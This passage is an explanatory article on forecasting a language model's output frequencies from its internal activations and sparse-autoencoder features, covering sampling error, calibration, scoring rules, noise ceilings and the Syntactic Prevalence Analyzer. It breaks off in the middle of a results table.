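# Predicting how often a language model will produce a given structure from its internal features, before it generates

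## What is forecast, and what the model has computed before it answers

Forecasting a language model's output frequency means estimating, before the model writes anything, what share of its answers to a prompt will have a given property, such as containing a comment or solving a maths problem correctly. The usual way to measure this share is to generate many answers and count those that have the property. Forecasting methods instead estimate it from numbers the model computes while processing the prompt.

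*Predictive Prompt Analysis* (Lee, Kang and Yoo, 2025) describes a developer who uses a model to write Python functions and wants each function to handle its own errors with a try-except clause (code that attempts an operation and sets out what should happen if it fails). The developer has five candidate instructions to attach to each programming task. One is empty, and the others range from "It might be helpful to add an exception handler", through two blunt orders, to "Please, with all my heart, include an exception handler." The developer can't easily tell from the wording which instruction will produce a handler most consistently, and Lee and colleagues say that finding out by generation takes hundreds or thousands of answers.

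### Runs and output frequency

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. An early draw affects all the later ones. For example, a function that begins by checking its input may never get a try-except clause, while another answer to the same prompt has one in its third line.

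One complete answer sampled in this way is a run (many papers call it a rollout). The output frequency of a prompt is the share of runs in which the answer would have the target property if we could sample forever. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) defines it for correct answers by scoring each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then taking the expected score over all the answers the model might produce. The paper estimates that value by averaging the scores over K runs, with K = 50 for its smaller models and only 5 for the larger GPT-OSS-20B, to save compute.

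The developer's question concerns more than one prompt, because each instruction goes with many programming tasks and each combination is a prompt with its own output frequency. The output frequency for a set of prompts is the average of the frequencies of the prompts in it.

### How many runs it takes

If the true frequency is p and someone counts hits in n independent runs, the standard error of the observed share (roughly, its typical distance from p) is

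√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.3, ten runs give a standard error of about 0.145, so the developer could easily see one hit or five. A thousand runs bring it down to 0.0145. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs.

Comparing two instructions is even harder, because both counts have sampling error. Suppose one instruction truly yields a handler in 30% of runs and another in 40%. With ten runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.21, twice the gap itself. Reducing the error to half the gap, which is barely enough to tell the two apart, takes 180 runs per instruction, or 900 for all five.

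Over a set of prompts there is a further source of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a larger population. The average score then varies for two reasons: another draw would have brought easier or harder questions, and the model's answer to any one question changes from run to run. Repeating each question K times divides only the run-to-run variance by K. In Miller's worked example the success rates of the questions spread evenly between 0 and 1. Going from one run per question to two cuts the total variance by a third, six runs cut it by five ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. (A developer who cares only about one fixed list of tasks can ignore the variation between questions.)

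A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likeliest tokens. At zero, the software always takes the top token, so the answers stop varying. Miller advises against using temperature zero for this purpose because it changes the quantity under study. For a true-or-false question with a one-token answer, it would turn a 60% probability of "true" into a certainty.

The frequency of a rare structure is hard to estimate by sampling, because it can be above zero even when n runs produce no hits. A structure with frequency p is absent from all n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So after n runs without a hit, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it for samples above 30. The true rate could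 still be about 3% after 100 runs without a hit, or about 0.3% after 1,000. In a service that answers a million such prompts a day, 0.3% is 3,000 answers. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) adds that sampling gives no warning of a rare behaviour until it has occurred.

### Why the next-token probabilities are not enough

The model computes exact next-token probabilities at every step, so one-token answers don't require sampling. If a prompt makes the model answer a multiple-choice question in its first token, the probability of the correct letter is the output frequency, and Miller recommends using it directly.

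A try-except clause spans many tokens and can begin almost anywhere in the answer. A Python function typically opens with the word "def" whether or not a handler follows ten lines later, so two instructions could give identical probabilities for the first token and very different frequencies of exception handling. What the developer needs is a sum over whole answers, which Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, write in a general form that here comes down to

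P(structure | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt) × [1 if the answer contains the structure, otherwise 0].

Any single term is easy to compute, since the probability of an answer is the product of its next-token probabilities, but there are too many terms. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, a number with 470 digits. Even very simple properties have this problem. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of computing the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love".

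*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that computing such a probability exactly, even by an algorithm that avoids the sum, is in general at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The proof constructs an artificial model that first writes m random bits. If the bits satisfy the formula, the model stops there; otherwise it writes one more symbol and then stops. Each next-token probability is easy to compute, but the probability that the answer stops straight after the bits equals the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, so computing it exactly would also give the number of solutions. This counting problem is among the hardest in a class called #P, and nobody knows an efficient method for solving it.

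The proof concerns exact values in the worst case, so it does not rule out approximation. Sampling is one approximation. Yidou-Weng and colleagues use another. They train a much simpler model, for which the sum is manageable, to imitate the language model's continuations, and they give it the language model's internal state so that it takes account of the prompt. A third option is to forecast directly from that internal state, and this depends on what the model has computed by the end of the prompt.

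### Prefill and decoding

*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases in how a model handles a request. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first output token. In decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, and it must process each new token before it can produce the next.

All the prompt's tokens are known at the start, so the hardware can process them in parallel. Each token of the answer depends on the tokens sampled before it, so the model has to generate them one at a time. *VPP* (2026), a paper on serving long prompts, explains that prefill also caches intermediate results for each prompt token. The decoding steps reuse these results, so they don't have to process the prompt again.

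Forecasting "without running the model" means forecasting without generating answers (decoding). The prompt must still pass through the network once (prefill). Prefill often takes fewer resources than decoding, and *AlignedServe* (2026) cites a ratio as low as 1/200 when the hardware serves few requests at a time. But the ratio depends on the workload. In one production record of coding requests that Agrawal and colleagues list, the median prompt had 1,928 tokens and the median answer had 8. Such requests leave little decoding to skip.

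### Activations and probes

During prefill, the prompt passes through a stack of processing stages called layers. The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 has 26. At each layer, the model computes an activation, a vector of numbers, for each token position. The vector may have 512 or 1,024 entries in small research models and has several thousand in larger ones.

The activation at a given position can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the final prompt position has access to the entire prompt. For this reason, *PreMaQ* (Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses the activation at that position to predict how maintainable a model's code will be. The model also computes the probabilities of its first output token from this position. In a chat model, the prompt usually ends with a few fixed tokens that follow the user's words and mark the start of the model's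 turn. Lugoloobi and colleagues try several of these final positions, and every layer, and choose among them by cross-validation.

Researchers turn an activation into a forecast by training a probe, a small predictor of some property. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Researchers fit the weights on prompts for which they have already run the model and measured how often the structure appears. After that, a forecast for a new prompt requires one prefill and a weighted sum.

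Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes to predict the exact token that a model would write some steps later. On ordinary text, accuracy fell with every step, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from overall token frequencies. In rhyming couplets, probes at the line break after the first line recovered the rhyme word much better than this baseline, although the word was on average eight tokens away. This signal grew stronger with model size. So where the prompt constrains a later part of the answer, the final prompt position can carry information about how the model will meet that constraint. A forecast of exception handlers also needs less detail than a prediction of an exact token, since any try-except clause anywhere in the answer counts.

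A probe can recover information that the model does not use. Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only one of the models they tested, Gemma-3-27B, then switched to the new rhyme, in 63% of samples at the most effective layer. The others kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line. This is less of a problem for a forecast than for an explanation, because a signal that the model doesn't use later can still correlate with the answer. But it raises the suspicion that a successful probe has picked up little more than the prompt's wording.

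### Sparse autoencoders and features

The separate numbers in an activation mean little by themselves. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from the observation that a single neuron often responds in several unrelated contexts. One hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so have to let the concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that tries to pull them apart. It encodes an activation x as a long list f of features, nearly all of them zero, and then decodes the list into an approximation x̂ of the original:

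f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W's and b's are learned parameters, and σ sets negative or small entries to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on active features, which favours reconstructing the activation from few features.

In an invented example, an activation has three numbers, (3.0, 2.0, 0.1), and an SAE has five features, each with its own direction. To encode the activation, the SAE multiplies it by each direction, entry by entry, adds up the products for that direction, and drops any sum below a threshold of 0.5.

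| Feature | Direction | Sum of products | Encoded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| error handling | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Python code | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| comments | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |
| poetry | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.72 | 0 |
| legal terms | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −1.12 | 0 |

To decode, it multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's value and adds the results: 3.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.0 × (0, 1, 0) = (3.0, 2.0, 0). This loses the 0.1 but describes the activation with two named entries.

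Real SAEs are far larger. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (*Gemma Scope*, 2024) released SAEs with about 16,400 features for every layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and Lee and colleagues built their forecasting tool, the Syntactic Prevalence Analyzer (SPA), on one such set. He, Wang and colleagues (*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 features on a small Qwen3 model, with about 80 or 160 features active at each token.

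People or another language model name an SAE's features after it is trained, by looking at the text on which each feature is active. Some features are easy to describe. Cunningham and colleagues found one that responds only to apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the model's score for a following "s". To test how well other features could be described, they had GPT-4 write a description of each of the first five features in one layer, then predict from it where the feature would be active. The correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. Lieberum and colleagues called SAEs "still an immature technique" in 2024 and noted that the field had no agreed measure of their quality. A forecast that counts features by name is therefore uncertain too, because the names may be inaccurate.

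### Three things a forecast can deliver

The developer with five instructions needs only a ranking, which SPA provides by scoring each instruction and listing them from highest to lowest. An instruction that scores 4 should produce exception handlers more often than one that scores 2, but the scores are not frequencies. The true frequencies could be 90% and 80%, or 3% and 1%, so the developer cannot tell from the ranking whether even the best instruction is good enough.

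To do that, the developer needs a calibrated frequency for the prompt. Forecasts are calibrated if, across all the prompts with a forecast of 0.3, about 30% of runs have the property, and likewise for every other value. Forecasts can rank prompts correctly without being calibrated. For example, forecasts of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for prompts with true frequencies of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 are in the right order but far too high. Lugoloobi and colleagues train probes on the success rate of each question, but they score those probes by rank correlation, which measures how well the probes order the questions and does not measure whether their predictions are calibrated.

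An evaluator concerned with everything users might type needs a frequency over a distribution of prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define this frequency as the probability that a prompt drawn at random from a specified distribution leads to an output with a given property. They set the temperature to zero, so the output depends only on which prompt is drawn. They focus on rates between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion, for which a sample of ordinary size almost always contains no such outputs.

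At a normal temperature, an overall rate of 1% across a distribution of prompts may mean that every prompt produces the output once in a hundred runs, or that one prompt in a hundred produces it every time. Calibrated frequencies for individual prompts would distinguish these cases, and averaging them over the distribution would also give the overall rate.

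## How a forecast is checked against actual runs

Although a forecasting method is meant to make generating answers unnecessary, researchers have to generate them to check it. They run the model repeatedly on each test prompt, count how often the target structure appears, and compare the counts with the forecasts.

### The standard test

Researchers first fix the model, the prompts and the decoding settings, because the frequency of an output depends on all three. Lugoloobi and colleagues, for example, ran GPT-OSS-20B at temperature 1.0 with a limit of 131,072 tokens, but ran the Qwen2.5-Math models at temperature 0.7 with a limit of 3,000. A length limit alone can lower a success rate, because it can cut off a response before the model states its answer.

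Researchers next generate K runs for each prompt and use a detector to check whether each run has the target property. For a try-except clause, the detector can be a parser, a program that breaks code into its grammatical parts. For working code, it is usually a test suite, which runs the code on inputs with known results. For a maths problem, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. Some properties, such as politeness, have no mechanical test, so researchers typically ask another language model to judge each answer.

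The comparison must use prompts that played no part in building the predictor. A probe has thousands of weights, so it can nearly memorise its training prompts. Lugoloobi and colleagues divided MATH, a collection of competition problems, into 6,000 problems for training, 1,500 for validation and 5,000 for testing. They used the validation problems to choose among candidate probes, then scored the chosen probe once on the test problems. The separate test set matters because the best of many candidates often does well partly by luck. One of their probes, for GPT-OSS-20B on grade-school maths, scored 0.921 in validation and 0.629 in the test, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

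Smaller collections have too few prompts for three separate sets. Wakamatsu and colleagues divided each of their coding benchmarks into five parts, trained a predictor on four parts, and used it to forecast results on the fifth. They repeated this until every task had a forecast from a predictor that had not been trained on it.

### Measures of agreement

In this made-up example, a method forecasts how often a model will produce an exception handler for each of five prompts, and the developer then runs each prompt 50 times.

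| Prompt | Handlers in 50 runs | Observed frequency | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| B | 2 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| C | 5 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| D | 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| E | 22 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The forecasts rank the prompts in exactly the right order, but they are all far too high. The method therefore looks excellent if the measure is ranking, and useless if the measure is how close each forecast is to the actual frequency.

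Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a rising straight line when forecasts f are plotted against observed frequencies o:

r = Σ(f − f̄)(o − ō) / √(Σ(f − f̄)² × Σ(o − ō)²),

where f̄ and ō are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and here it is 0.92. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, as *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) defines it in comparing predicted with measured success rates. It is exactly 1 here, because the two orders match.

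Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, 0.54 in this case. R-squared compares the squared errors with those of a lazy forecaster who states the overall average, 0.16, for every prompt:

R² = 1 − Σ(o − f)² / Σ(o − ō)².

A perfect forecast scores 1 and the lazy one scores 0. The forecasts in the table score −11.5.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to yes-or-no outcomes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen run with a handler had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen run without one, counting ties as half. The AUROC over the 250 runs is 0.80. No set of forecasts for these prompts could score higher, since even prompt E produced 28 runs without a handler. AUROC needs enough examples of both outcomes. Lugoloobi and colleagues report a test AUROC of 0.286, worse than guessing, for GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting on 30 problems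 from AIME, a school mathematics competition. The model solves about 96% of AIME problems, so a set of 30 would contain only one or two failures.

To check calibration, researchers group prompts with similar forecasts and compare each group's average forecast with its observed frequency. A plot of these pairs is called a reliability diagram. A calibrated method's points lie along the diagonal, but all five points here lie far below it.

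*Forecast verification*, a reference site by meteorologists, warns that a forecast with large errors can still have a good correlation, and that AUROC is also insensitive to bias. A developer who needs a handler in at least 80% of answers would accept D and E based on their forecasts, but neither would meet that requirement.

In this example, subtracting 0.54 from every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged, cuts the mean absolute error to about 0.06, and raises R-squared to 0.85, the square of the Pearson correlation. *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* interprets a squared correlation as potential skill, as opposed to actual skill. But the developer could find the 0.54 only by running the model. The subtraction also turns the forecast for prompt A into −0.04, which is impossible for a frequency. Lugoloobi and colleagues correct their yes-or-no probes with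 Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the validation data and so keeps every corrected forecast between 0 and 1.

### Why squared error rewards honest forecasts

A scoring rule assigns a number to each pair of forecast and outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by stating something other than their true belief, and strictly proper if they would always expect a worse score by doing so. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats them as penalties, so lower is better.

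Squared error is strictly proper. Suppose a prompt yields a handler with probability p, the forecast is q, and the developer scores it against one run, counting 1 for a handler and 0 for none. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster has no control over the second term, and the first is zero only when q = p. If p is 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected penalty of 0.21, a forecast of 0.5 has 0.25, and a forecast of 0 has 0.30.

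When a forecast is checked against a single run, absolute error can reward reporting something other than the true probability. If a structure appears with probability 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 0 has an expected error of only 0.30. The problem fades when the target is a frequency from many runs.

Correlation gives forecasters no reason to report the frequencies they actually expect, either. Doubling every forecast leaves Pearson correlation unchanged, as does any order-preserving change for Spearman correlation. The next table scores four sets of forecasts for prompts A to E. The last column gives the Brier score, which is the average squared error over all 250 individual runs.

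| Forecasts | Pearson correlation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The observed frequencies | 1.00 | 0.111 |
| Twice the observed frequencies | 1.00 | 0.160 |
| 0.16 for every prompt | undefined | 0.134 |
| The original 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.406 |

The doubled forecasts correlate perfectly with the observed frequencies but have a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 0.16. The constant forecast is calibrated, because the average frequency across the prompts was 0.16, but it is the same for every prompt and so can't be used to tell them apart. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal as making forecasts as sharp (concentrated) as possible while keeping them calibrated.

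A low Brier score can also mislead when the structure is rare. If the structure appears in 1% of runs, always forecasting zero gives a score of 0.01, so the score needs to be compared with that of a constant forecast, as in R-squared. Squared error is also nearly the same for a forecast of one in a thousand as for one in a million, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a different proper score for very small probabilities. Forecasts of a whole distribution of answers need a generalisation of the Brier score, such as the energy score.

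### The limit that noisy targets set

The observed frequencies are estimates from K runs, so even a forecast of the true rates would not match them exactly. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they test models of the brain against noisy recordings, and they call the highest attainable correlation the noise ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) defines it for single recordings as the correlation between the noise-free signal and the recorded one.

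For output frequencies the ceiling follows in a few steps. Let p be a prompt's true rate and V the variance of p across prompts. The observed frequency is o = p + e, where e is the sampling error. For a given prompt, e averages zero and has variance p(1 − p)/K. The variance of the observed frequencies is therefore

Var(o) = V + E[p(1 − p)]/K,

where E means the average over prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance. Since e averages zero at every value of p, the covariance between p and o is just V. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation of a perfect forecast with the observed frequencies:

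V / √(V × Var(o)) = √(V / (V + E[p(1 − p)]/K)).

On average, no other forecast will correlate better with the observed frequencies. The sampling error is unrelated to anything the forecaster can read in the prompt, so a forecast's correlation with those frequencies equals its correlation with the true rates multiplied by this limit.

In Miller's example of rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 1/12 and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6, so the limit simplifies to 1/√(1 + 2/K). The table also covers a strong model whose success rates are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.

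| Runs per prompt | Limit, rates from 0 to 1 | Limit, rates from 0.8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

With five runs per prompt, a correlation of 0.40 could mean a mediocre forecast in the first case and a perfect one in the second. This complicates a finding by Lugoloobi and colleagues, who conclude that extended reasoning makes a model's success harder to read from its activations. On questions from the AMC, another school competition, the Spearman correlation of their probes for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as they raised the model's reasoning effort. But they estimated each success rate from only five runs, and the model's accuracy rose from 60% to 84%, so the correlation that a perfect forecast would reach may have fallen too. The correlation of a word-frequency baseline, which doesn't use the activations, also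 dropped, from 0.42 to 0.25.

Researchers can estimate the limit from the runs they already have. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives the method for human ratings of speech, films and music. For yes-or-no runs, researchers estimate V by subtracting the average of o(1 − o)/(K − 1) from the variance of the observed frequencies. For prompts A to E, this gives a limit of 0.96, but five prompts are too few for a reliable figure. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

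The square of Cumlin's limit should match the correlation between two independent rounds of rating. When Cumlin split the raters of a speech dataset into halves, the two figures were 0.798 and 0.801. The limit also helps show where a predictor does poorly. One speech-quality predictor had a correlation of 0.93 against a limit of 0.97 on one kind of clip, and 0.39 against a limit of 0.70 on clips with bursts of distortion. Noisy ratings explain part of that drop, but the predictor could still improve.

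*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) applies a noise ceiling to a related forecast of which maths problems a model will solve more often after further training. It divides the squared correlation by the squared ceiling to get the share of the predictable variation that a signal captures. For one base model, the best signal available before training had a correlation of 0.52 with the gains, and the ceiling on those problems was 0.95, so the signal captured 30% of the predictable variation. A correlation of 0.6 would capture about half of the predictable variation if the ceiling were 0.85, and 37% if it were 0.98.

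A yes-or-no label based on repeated runs is still noisy. Some researchers label a problem solvable if any of 256 runs succeeds. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a problem with a small success rate can then pass in one evaluation and fail in the next. At a true rate of 1 in 256, the problem is labeled solvable 63% of the time, and two evaluations disagree in nearly half of cases. Several successes are much stronger evidence, because if the true rate has not changed, five successes across two evaluations of equal size will all fall in the first only about 3% of the time.

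### What a wider claim needs

A high correlation on held-out prompts shows that a method works for one model, one kind of prompt and one set of decoding settings. It doesn't show that the method is worth using, since a developer could also generate a few answers and count. Lee and colleagues included this comparison. For each instruction they generated ten answers, one for each of the ten programming problems that their own tool analysed, and counted the target structures. The counts had an average correlation of 0.740 with the results on the full set of 427 problems. (With five to eight instructions in most of their comparisons, any single correlation is imprecise.)

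A baseline of a few real runs can be strong. By the noise formula, its expected correlation with a separate set of test runs is the product of the two sets' limits. If true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the test uses 50 runs per prompt, the baseline's correlation with the observed frequencies is 0.57 with one run per prompt, 0.69 with two and 0.83 with five. Under those conditions, a probe with a correlation of 0.65 ranks prompts better than one real run but worse than two. The probe may still be the better choice if the runs are long.

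A text-only baseline tests whether the activations improve the forecast beyond what the words of the prompt allow. It should use the same kind of predictor as the probe, trained on the same prompts, so that only the input differs. Lugoloobi and colleagues give their linear models word frequencies or the number of words. Wakamatsu and colleagues use a stronger baseline, a vector that a separate small language model computes from the prompt. In both papers, text alone predicts a good deal.

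Testing on prompts from a new source shows whether the predictor has learned something general or only patterns specific to one benchmark. Wakamatsu and colleagues trained on three coding benchmarks and tested on the fourth. For code that the model Phi-4 wrote on LiveCodeBench, the Spearman correlation between the predictions and a 100-point maintainability index was 0.77 when they trained on the same benchmark and 0.67 when they trained on the other three. The mean absolute error rose from 7.2 points to 20.2. The predictor still ranked the code nearly as well, but its predicted values were much less accurate, so reporting only the correlation would have hidden most of the decline.

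A forecast needs to be checked separately at each decoding setting. In another of Miller's true-or-false examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions, and the average success rate is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at temperature zero. Forecasts that were perfectly calibrated at the normal temperature would be wrong at zero, even though the prompts and activations are identical.

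### Errors made by the detector

Everything so far assumes that the detector classifies each run correctly. *Forecast verification* notes that people mostly ignore errors in their observations, which is acceptable if those errors are much smaller than the forecast's. In language-model evaluations, the detector's errors are not always that small.

Even mechanical detectors make mistakes. A text search for "try" would count comments that contain the word. Wakamatsu and colleagues dropped 42 tasks from BigCodeBench because the benchmark's own reference solutions failed its tests on their machines, so correct code could have counted as a failure. Duan found that one base model often failed to finish with a final answer in the required format. Its measured success rate therefore partly reflected formatting, and some of its apparent gains from training came from correcting this failure. Duan's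 main analysis keeps only the 249 of 395 problems on which at most a quarter of the base model's responses lacked a final answer.

With a judge model, mistakes can swamp a rare property. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of the runs that have the property and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. At a true frequency p, it will report

0.9p + 0.05(1 − p).

Suppose a judge misses 10% of the outputs that contain the structure and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. A true frequency of 50% would then be measured as 47.5%, which is close enough for most purposes, but a true frequency of 1% would be measured as 5.85%, nearly six times too high. More runs would reduce the random error but not this bias. Researchers can estimate the two error rates on a hand-labelled sample and use them to correct the measured frequency, but for rare structures the result is sensitive to small errors in those estimates.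 If the false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same measurement of 5.85% would imply a true frequency of about 2.2%.

Training can tolerate much more detector error than measurement can. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added errors to the rewards used to train models to code. At noise rates from 5% to 20%, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model finished within one percentage point of its result with clean rewards. In measurement, a detector that reversed 10% of its verdicts at random would count a structure in 10.8% of runs when its true frequency was 1%.

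If the judge's error rates are the same for every prompt, the reported frequencies may be wrong but will still rank the prompts correctly. If the judge favours long answers, it will overstate the success rate of prompts that tend to produce long answers. A probe can learn this bias from the training labels, and testing on held-out prompts won't reveal it, because the same judge labelled them.

A score can therefore be too high when some of the labels are wrong. *TamilEOT* (2026), on software that detects when a speaker on the telephone has finished, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct. A system that agreed with the labels much more often than that would be reproducing the labellers' mistakes. The estimate comes from 197 clips that one person checked by ear, and three of that person's judgements were also wrong.

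## Counting prompt features without training: the Syntactic Prevalence Analyzer

The Syntactic Prevalence Analyzer (SPA) forecasts how common a structure will be in a model's output by finding the features that represent the structure and counting how often they are active in the prompt. The developer gives SPA a short description of the structure, such as "a try-except clause", and the instructions it will rank.

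SPA uses a language model and an SAE that are already trained, and it has no weights of its own to fit, so the developer doesn't need a collection of past runs. *Can We Predict the Effect of Prompts?* (Lee, Kang and Yoo, 2025), the preprint version of *Predictive Prompt Analysis*, presents SPA as a first demonstration that a tool could forecast a prompt's effect before anyone runs the prompt on a benchmark. Lee and colleagues described SPA in a ten-minute talk in the "Ideas, Visions and Reflections" track at FSE 2025, a software engineering conference.

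### Finding the features for a structure

SPA first identifies which of the SAE's 16,384 features relate to the target structure by comparing two short prompts. In the positive prompt, a user asks for an example of a try-except clause, and a prewritten reply agrees and names the structure again, followed by a Python function called "example" that contains only the word "return". The negative prompt is the same except that it never names the structure, so the user asks only for "an example".

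SPA measures features only on the code tokens, which are identical in the two prompts and contain no exception handler. But the activation at each token also depends on everything before it, so if a feature is more active on the code in the positive prompt, the extra words must be the cause. Features for Python code in general, or for the word "write", should be about equally active in both prompts and cancel out.

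For each feature, SPA computes

d = (sum of its activations on the code tokens, positive prompt) − (the same sum, negative prompt)

and keeps the five features with the largest d. In this invented example, it keeps only two.

| Feature | Sum, positive prompt | Sum, negative prompt | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| throwing errors | 6.5 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
| handling failures | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Python code | 31.4 | 31.0 | 0.4 |

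The feature for Python code is by far the most active, but SPA drops it because it is almost as active when nobody has mentioned exceptions.

The choice of features is based on a single pair of prompts, so it may depend on that template's wording. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report from the team that makes the Qwen models, describes a more common version of this method. Researchers compare each feature's average activation between a group of examples that clearly show a property and a group that don't.

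### Scoring the instructions

SPA then joins each instruction to the same ten programming problems, drawn at random, and passes the resulting prompts through the model. The model writes no code at this stage. For each prompt p and each chosen feature τ, SPA computes the fraction of the prompt's tokens on which the feature is active:

f = (tokens on which τ is active) / (all tokens in p).

The instruction's score P is the sum of these fractions over all the chosen features and all the prompts:

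P = Σ_τ Σ_p f.

One problem would be enough to compute a score, and Lee and colleagues use ten to reduce noise.

Suppose a developer wants to compare instruction A, "Handle errors.", with instruction B, "It would be nice if the code could also handle any errors." The example uses the two features chosen above and two programming problems.

| Prompt | Tokens | "Throwing errors" active on | "Handling failures" active on | Sum of fractions |
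|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, problem 1 | 40 | 6 | 2 | 0.20 |
| A, problem 2 | 50 | 5 | 1 | 0.12 |
| B, problem 1 | 50 | 5 | 1 | 0.12 |
| B, problem 2 | 60 | 6 | 0 | 0.10 |

A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.22, so SPA ranks A first.

SPA uses activation strength to choose features but ignores it here, so a token on which a feature is barely active counts as much as one on which it is strongly active. The five features also have equal weight, so one that is active on a large and varying share of tokens can decide the ranking by itself.

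P is a ranking score, not a frequency. With five features and ten prompts, it is a sum of fifty fractions, so a score of 4 means a chosen feature is active on 8% of a prompt's tokens on average. A developer could try to convert scores to frequencies by running the model on two of the instructions, drawing a straight line through the two results, and using it to estimate the frequencies for the other instructions. Lee and colleagues did not test this. Each structure would need its own line, because SPA chooses different features for each.

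Because f is a fraction of all the tokens, irrelevant text lowers the score. Suppose the developer's company adds a 40-token note about code formatting to instruction A, and neither feature is active on the note. The prompts now have 80 and 90 tokens, but the same number of active tokens as before. A's score falls from 0.32 to 0.17, below B's, although the note may have no effect on how often the model handles errors. Without the division, longer prompts would tend to score higher because they have more tokens on which a feature could be active.

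Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only prompts of equal length. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does so in an experiment on subject-verb agreement, comparing prompts with the same number of tokens and matching words in the same positions. Lee and colleagues, however, compared instructions of different lengths.

### The experiment

Lee and colleagues tested SPA on the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They used SAEs for layers 1, 9, 16 and 25, and scored the prompts separately with each.

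The target structures were try-except clauses, comments and print statements. For each, Lee and colleagues wrote one set of instructions and one set of few-shot prompts, which show the model worked examples before the problem. The exception and print sets each have five instructions, in tones from hesitant to commanding. The comment set has eight, including three that tell Gemma not to write comments, because it tends to write them without being asked. The few-shot prompts contain zero to four examples for exceptions, but only zero to three for comments and print statements because the machines ran out of memory. The test covers about 31 prompts in all.

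To get the actual counts, Lee and colleagues ran every prompt three times on the 427 problems in a hand-checked version of MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a collection of short programming tasks. They then counted every appearance of the structure across the 1,281 answers per prompt. This total differs slightly from the output frequency, which is the share of answers that contain the structure at least once. A function with four comments adds four to the total but counts as only one answer containing a comment. The difference is probably small for try-except clauses and could be large for comments.

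They made five forecasts for each set, averaged the correlations, and compared SPA with the baseline of ten generated answers per prompt. The table gives the Pearson correlations with the true counts.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Ten generated answers | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 16 | Layer 25 |
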